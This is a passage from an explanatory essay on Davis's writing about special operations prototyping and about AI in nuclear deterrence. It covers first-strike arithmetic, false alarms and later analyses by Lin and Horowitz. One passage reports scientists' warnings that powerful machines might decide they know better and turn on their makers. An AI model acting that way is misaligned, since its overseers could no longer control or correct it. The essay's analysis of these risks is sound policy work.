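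*The Role of Special Operations Forces in Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2021), a chapter of the volume, returns to the older concern. Its premise is that norms and other constraints on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have weakened, while the weapons have become easier to get and more attractive to adversaries. Davis had relied heavily on those norms in 2011. If they are failing, countering these weapons depends more on intelligence and force, the part of the field he taught in Monterey.

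### Special operations forces as a laboratory

The chapter *Special Operations Forces as a Rapid Prototyping Laboratory* (Blanken and Swintek, 2021) makes one of the most concrete proposals in the same volume. Special operations units would test new equipment and methods during real deployments, and officers studying at military graduate schools such as NPS would design the tests.

They compared the Cold War system of military invention to a lighthouse. Leaders at the top surveyed the threats, decided what the forces needed and directed everyone below to supply it. This worked because the United States had one main opponent that it understood well, and because the Pentagon paid for much of the relevant science. Its great success was the combination of stealth aircraft, advanced sensors and precision-guided weapons developed to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc.

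Blanken and Swintek thought those conditions no longer held. The threats were now many and poorly understood, and the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2016. They proposed a system more like a Christmas tree. The star at the top would represent continued work on needs everyone agrees on, and the lights all over the tree would represent units making their own improvements.

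Blanken and Swintek tried to turn "rapid prototyping," already a fashionable phrase in the Pentagon, into a research method. They began with field experiments, which are controlled tests in the place where soldiers will use the equipment. They complained that much of what the military calls field experimentation is a demonstration in an empty field on an American base. They also suggested natural experiments, which use existing circumstances for comparison. If American troops are working in two very similar Afghan provinces, they can try an innovation in one and compare the results with the other. Finally, they wanted units to look for patterns in their past experience, a practice that soldiers call "lessons learned" and that armies do badly.

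The chapter mentions AI only in this discussion. Blanken and Swintek quoted a British general who expected battlefield feedback to pour into a "data lake", where machine learning would find ways to improve operations. They treated this as a bet on immature technology and preferred methods that researchers already understood. That was reasonable in 2021. AI systems are much better at analysing data now, but they would still need a fair comparison between units that had the new equipment and units that did not, which the experiments are supposed to provide.

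They chose special operations forces because these units deploy all over the world, carry out many kinds of missions and select mature soldiers who are comfortable with risk. The graduate students would bring research training, time and knowledge of how the military works, and they already have to write a thesis.

The chapter's main historical case is GPS. The United States launched the first GPS satellites in 1978, but the technology was largely untested in combat until the Gulf War of 1991, when special operations teams used it to find their way across the desert behind Iraqi lines. Afterwards the Army ordered receivers for all its armoured vehicles. In Afghanistan in 2001, small teams working with the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's Afghan opponents, used handheld receivers to map the front lines and direct bombs. Two years later in northern Iraq, commanders could track their units' positions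 and so let them spread out further.

This shows that special operations forces were useful early users of GPS. It is weaker support for the Christmas tree, because GPS came out of the lighthouse. The Pentagon decided it needed the system, paid for it and spent years building it, which no small unit could have done. There was also no experiment in Blanken and Swintek's sense, because nobody compared similar units with and without receivers. Conventional forces used GPS in 1991 too, and the chapter attributes the later demand only partly to its success in that war.

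Defence against small drones fits the proposal better. Companies were selling many devices to stop the drones but had tested them only in controlled conditions. Units in Afghanistan and Syria faced real drones, so they could try the devices, order more of those that worked and drop the rest. Blanken and Swintek admitted that this case lacked the link to graduate schools that their model requires.

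They found that link in the Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK), mapping and messaging software that lets soldiers see each other's positions on a phone or tablet. Special operations officers at graduate school worked on versions for advising partner forces remotely and for use in command centres. Four NPS students wrote their 2018 thesis on the use in command centres. Some of the officers later used the improved devices in the field. Blanken and Swintek say students spearheaded ATAK, but this gives the students too much credit, because the Air Force Research Laboratory had started it years earlier. The students improved an existing tool, which is probably a realistic expectation for an 18-month degree.

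All three cases are successes, which makes it hard to judge how often this kind of testing would work. A fair assessment would include equipment that special operations units liked but the rest of the military could not use. That risk is considerable because the qualities that make these soldiers good testers also make them unrepresentative. A device that a hand-picked sergeant with ten years' experience can operate under fire may be too difficult for a nineteen-year-old recruit. Blanken and Swintek acknowledged that commanders can rarely assign units to a test at random, but they gave little attention to the other drawbacks of experimenting in a war. A jammer that fails in Syria rather than on a test range may get people killed, and the enemy can observe how new equipment is used.

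The Christmas tree is also in some tension with the article Blanken wrote with Davis, which called for leaders to rank military needs and buy accordingly. The tree encourages units to solve whatever problem is in front of them. The star could in principle provide the ranking, but someone would still have to decide which local successes deserve money for the whole force, and the chapter has no procedure for that.

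### The latest public record

Davis's next book was the novel *Above Scorched Skies* (Davis, 2024), about a war that begins with Chinese and Indian soldiers fighting with sticks and spikes in the Himalayas and eventually destroys most of the satellites in low orbit. According to the Center for Global Security Research, it was the first novel Livermore had published. The idea came from George du Mais of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. He had told Davis that the government had plenty of plans for fighting in orbit but little idea of how a global war would unfold there.

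The novel's ending combines the two sides of Davis's work. The American president starts a programme to help Russia, China and others secure their nuclear weapons, similar to the one for former Soviet states that Davis had held up as a model in 2011, while American laboratories work overtime on new warheads. Davis wrote in the prologue that he had taken liberties with the facts and wanted to stimulate discussion, so the plot reflects his worries and isn't a forecast.

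The author note in the June 2024 novel calls Davis a senior fellow at CGSR and does not mention NPS. A July 2024 copy of his Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory biography still lists both posts, but its text is several years older, since it describes his 2019 AI study as forthcoming. The notes for *The Inflection Point in Global Politics*, an interview with Davis on the nuclear deterrence podcast NucleCast, also list both posts, but they are undated and repeat the Livermore biography, so they do not show whether he was still teaching in 2024.

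The Center for Global Security Research's publication list has entries up to May 2026, but the latest under Davis's name is *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment*, a paper from May 2024. A bookseller dates a commercial paperback of his novel to 17 August 2024. These records do not show which posts, if any, he holds now.

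## Artificial intelligence, deterrence and surprise: the 2019 study and its record since

In the closing chapter of the 2018 volume on strategic latency, Davis and Nacht reported that the contributors had split over whether AI was a true strategic game changer. Some ranked it near the top of any historical list of game changers. Others doubted that anyone had data reliable enough for a machine to predict events or to be dependable in military operations. Both sides agreed that AI would matter most in combination with other technologies. A swarm of AI-guided drones with unconventional weapons might give an army an unprecedented advantage in battle, though perhaps still nothing like that of an atomic bomb.

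### The Livermore workshop

On 20 and 21 September 2018, CGSR and Technology for Global Security, a non-governmental organisation, brought officials, scholars, engineers and company representatives to Livermore to discuss the question further. Loss (2018) wrote in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* that the task was to decide whether governments would have to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade.

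Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) summarised the discussion in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* and admitted that direct evidence was scarce. They described two dangers familiar from the Cold War. In peacetime, each country may fear that its rival is pulling ahead in AI and spend more to keep up, which frightens the rival. In a crisis, a country that really is ahead may leave its opponent with a choice between escalating and losing.

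Some participants thought an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought the technology was far from ready, because neural networks made frequent mistakes and nobody could trace the reasons. A disarming first strike destroys an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them. The summary calls a successful one "premature", but adds that merely believing an adversary was considering such a strike could be destabilising. The summary also describes it as highly unlikely that any government would knowingly let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

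The reading list included Lora Saalman's work on China. According to Loss's summary, Saalman found Chinese analysts preoccupied with the risk that their sensors would miss a stealthy attack. More automation and a readiness to launch on warning would reduce that risk, but would also make a false alarm more likely to lead to a real launch.

### What Davis expected AI to do

Davis drew on the workshop for *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, which CGSR published in March 2019. A companion report from that February, *AI and the Military*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, then called Technology for Global Security), drew on the same workshop and an earlier meeting in June 2018. In October 2019 *PRISM*, a journal of the National Defense University, printed a rearranged version of Davis's paper.

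Davis wanted to set an agenda and said he would not go deeply into any one part of it. The paper is a survey with no experiment, data set or formal model, so its conclusions are his informed judgements after three decades of work on nuclear policy.

He began by distinguishing narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from general AI, which would reproduce the functions of the human brain. He and most experts he had read thought general AI was still a long way off. Narrow AI was already in wide use, mostly as software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. He called it a great advance in finding needles in haystacks, "as long as you know what you are looking for".

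Davis then divided military uses of AI by their likely effects. Operational uses change how armed forces fight a campaign, while strategic uses could also affect whether a war starts, how far it spreads and whether it turns nuclear.

His first operational example was autonomous vehicles. Better navigation software would let drones cross hostile terrain alone and might eventually let mixed groups of land, sea and air drones adjust immediately to an enemy's movements. The second was simulation, which weapons laboratories already used to check, without exploding a warhead, that old ones still worked. AI could also let wargame designers vary the weapons, allies and interventions, and then analyse the results. The third was intelligence analysis, where agencies were collecting more than their staff could read. A Livermore project used neural networks to search text, images and video for signs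 of weapons programmes, and other software combined trade and financial records with secret intelligence to trace smuggling networks. Davis, who had once led a group that worked on such networks, thought using AI in intelligence analysis would help stability because better information should lead to better decisions.

The strategic uses of AI depend heavily on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means finding and tracking military targets with sensors and analysis. The Pentagon's Project Maven had started by using AI to look for Islamic State fighters in drone video. Davis expected similar software eventually to combine data from satellites, aircraft, ships and computer networks into one picture, fast enough to guide an attack. He cited a Defense Science Board study that found such integrated systems well suited to locating deployed missile batteries. They might therefore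 also be able to find mobile nuclear missiles.

AI could also help missile defences track incoming warheads and tell them from decoys. In cyber operations it could search an enemy's networks for weak points and a country's own networks for intruders, and Davis expected attackers and defenders to benefit equally. The most serious target would be nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders. A government that thought it was about to lose its NC3 might launch its nuclear weapons while it still could.

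The line between strategic and operational uses is not firm. In the PRISM version, Davis moved Project Maven from the strategic list to the operational one but kept integrated ISR as a strategic use. He explained that events on the battlefield can spill over. A system's effects therefore depend as much on where and against whom an army uses it as on what it does.

### How it could go wrong

Some of the dangers come from AI failures. Image-recognition software learns from examples, and an enemy can use camouflage, decoys or small changes to the data to exploit gaps in what it has learned. Davis cited a report on researchers who had made a Google system mistake a rifle for a helicopter. A similar error on a battlefield could send a missile to the wrong place, and the country it hit could not easily tell that it was an error.

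Operators who do not know how an AI system normally reaches its answers may not notice when someone has tampered with its data. Davis expected the problem to grow when several systems, built by different contractors and allies, operated near each other and near the enemy's, because they would react to one another in combinations that nobody had tested. People would still be involved, he noted, but they would belong to many agencies and chains of command and would be trying to coordinate at high speed.

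AI that works perfectly could also be dangerous, because it might leave no time for diplomacy. On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Kennedy waited, and the American and Soviet governments settled the crisis by diplomacy before the end of the month. Davis feared that faster systems would favour military action, because the software he had in mind would track the battlefield but have no information about the negotiations.

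The example only partly supports him. Kennedy could wait because American aircraft had photographed the missiles before they were all ready to fire. Software that found them a week earlier would have given him more time. Faster detection can help diplomats, but it does harm when commanders feel they must act just as quickly.

Davis is concerned throughout with military use and error. He did not treat AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, as a separate subject. In the introduction to the 2018 volume, Davis and Nacht mentioned scientists' warnings that powerful machines might misread human intentions and turn on their makers. They asked what would happen if machines decided they knew better, but left the question open and ended the book by stressing that people drive events at every stage. Gasser and colleagues excluded from the workshop's scope the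 question of whether automated systems will always respond to human preferences.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

The first danger Davis raised was that AI would make a disarming strike look possible. Better intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance would find more of the enemy's missiles, and better defences would stop more of those that survived the strike. He gave no figures, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

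Suppose a country has 100 single-warhead missiles, and its enemy can shoot down 80 per cent of the missiles fired at it. If the enemy strikes first and destroys 50, the country fires the other 50 and 10 get through. If better intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance let the enemy destroy 95, the country fires 5 and 1 gets through.

Davis's reasoning implies that even the second attack should not tempt a sane government. He wrote that destroying all but a few of an adversary's weapons would still carry catastrophic risks and leave open what happened afterwards. A single warhead could destroy the centre of a large city, and more than one might get through. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance that no warheads get through is about one in three, and the chance that two or more do is about one in four. The attacker would also be relying on estimates of 95 and 80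 per cent that no one had tested in a nuclear war.

The target would still react, because it cannot rely on the attacker to act sensibly. To land 10 warheads after losing 95 per cent of its force, it would need 1,000 missiles. It could instead harden its launchers or hide them better. Or it could launch all 100 missiles as soon as its sensors detected signs of an attack, and 20 would get through. This would require no new missiles, but a false alarm could then start the war. Davis expected all these kinds of countermeasures, and cited Vladimir Putin's announcement in March 2018 of weapons that supposedly no defence could stop. Russia justified them as preserving its ability to retaliate.

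### Why he thought deterrence would hold

Davis's first conclusion is therefore that AI could erode stability by making surprise attack seem more likely, even if the basic logic of deterrence stayed the same. He cited Pearl Harbor to show that knowing an adversary's capability is not enough. The United States knew in 1941 that Japan could send a fleet across the Pacific, but misjudged the risks that Japan's leaders would accept. The example fits poorly with his view that deterrence is sturdy, since Japan attacked a stronger country despite poor odds.

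Davis expected AI to have a mixed effect on regional stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years. Russia and China had built layers of sensors and missiles to keep American forces at a distance. If AI helped the United States and its allies get through these defenses, the allies would have more confidence in American protection, and attacking them would be less attractive. But a Russian or Chinese government that was losing a conventional war might turn to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Davis had studied the same danger in the India-Pakistan crisis of 2001-2002.

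His third conclusion was that competition in AI could strengthen deterrence under certain conditions. He thought that any lead would be temporary because rivals would develop their own versions of the same systems, and that competition can be stabilising when it preserves a balance of power.

Equality between competitors helps only when both forces can survive an attack. If both countries in the illustration can destroy 95 of the other's 100 missiles, they are equal but very unstable, because each does far better by firing first. Davis knew this, since he treated assured retaliation as central to deterrence, but he did not state the condition. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) emphasizes the danger of one country getting ahead. Davis would answer that leads do not last, although even a short one could be dangerous in a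 crisis.

The fourth conclusion was that uncertainty could bring unintended consequences. Davis listed several, including deepfakes that inflame the public and unforeseen combinations of AI with quantum computing. The most important is the possibility of tracking missile submarines, which governments rely on to survive a first strike because they are hard to find. He thought that tracking them successfully could push countries towards launching on warning.

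### The forecasts in 2026

Davis's view of general AI is the most dated part of the study. He treated it as distant, as most experts did in 2019, and gave no date for it. But the division between narrow tools and a far-off general machine fits current systems poorly, since one model can now write software, analyse documents and do advanced mathematics. Davis also treated superintelligence mainly as a subject for futurists. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials now regularly compare its possible arrival with that of the atomic bomb.

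The regional forecast runs until 2029, so it is too early for a final verdict. The adoption he expected is under way. American forces used Maven's software in February 2024 to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and NATO bought a version of the system in 2025. It is much harder to tell whether any of this has made war in Asia or Europe less likely. On nuclear weapons, Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the use of AI was at too early a stage to assess empirically.

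Davis also wrote that machine learning could not reliably predict elections, sports results or international conflicts, at least not well enough for decisions about war. His general claim about prediction needs revising, because AI systems were competitive with strong human forecasters in the 2026 contests run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

The second part still stands, because a forecasting contest differs greatly from a decision about war. The organisers write questions with clear answers and score contestants over many of them, so a few bad misses do little harm. The contestants also have no influence on the outcome. A president who asks whether an enemy will attack has to consider how the enemy will respond to the president's next move, and the enemy may be trying to deceive the forecaster. There may be only one such decision, with no later chance to make up for a mistake. The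 president must also decide how much risk is worth taking, which a forecast does not settle.

Davis warned that a 90 per cent success rate could mislead decision-makers, and the danger is greater when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 crises are about to end in an attack, and that a system judges 90 per cent of cases correctly, whether or not an attack is coming. It will detect 9 of the 10 attacks, but it will also give a warning in 99 of the 990 crises that would have ended peacefully, so eleven out of twelve of its warnings will be false.

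AI can still be used to think about war. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. This is close to the wargaming Davis approved of, provided officials treat the results as possibilities rather than predictions.

### Human control, and what it leaves out

In the March 2019 paper, Davis wrote that decisions of war and peace "cannot, and will not," be left to predictive analytics. The PRISM version keeps "cannot" but drops "will not". Governments have so far backed the bolder wording, at least in public. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, saw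 the agreement as part of a growing international consensus. France and Britain have made similar commitments, but Horowitz does not list Russia, which has the most warheads, among the countries that have done so.

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, welcomed such statements but thought they did not go far enough. He imagined a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human still makes the decision, as promised, but can base it only on what the machine has supplied. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias.

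Lin's best example is an American false alarm from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. The tape imitated the sensor data of a real attack so well that an AI combining all the sensors would almost certainly have reported one. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have realised that the attack was an exercise. Davis had worried mainly about data that was wrong or that an enemy had corrupted, but cleaner data would not have helped in this case.

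Lin and Davis agree on much, including the danger to submarines, but Lin ties the risk of AI more closely to the weapons it is used with. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may want to launch them on warning. A country without silo missiles would have less to fear from a faulty warning system, however much AI the system used.

Horowitz generalizes this point. He expects governments that are confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack to be cautious with AI, because they can wait and check. Governments without this confidence have more reason to automate and accept the risk of a mistake. In the first illustration, the country that can land only one warhead has the strongest motive to let software speed up its response. Horowitz thus explains why a frightened defender may be the one to use AI recklessly, whereas Davis concentrated on how AI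 would help the attacker.

Kimball (2026) noted in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Governments that see such gaps may lack the confidence that Horowitz's argument requires.

Horowitz also expects trust in AI to change over time. In their early enthusiasm, people rely on a system too much, and later they may trust it too little even after it has improved. Misplaced trust is particularly dangerous in early warning, because there have been so few nuclear attacks that developers must train the software on simulated ones. Davis treated unreliability mostly as a property of the technology, whereas Horowitz sees the danger in users misjudging how good a system is.

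The two later writers differ most on what governments can do together. Lin thinks a treaty limiting AI in nuclear forces very unlikely, because satellites cannot detect software and even an on-site inspector could not be sure what a computer was for. The participants at Livermore had reached much the same view in 2018. Horowitz puts more hope in measures that need less verification, such as an agreement to share information about military systems that use machine learning, modelled on the Cold War agreement to prevent incidents at sea between the American and Soviet navies.
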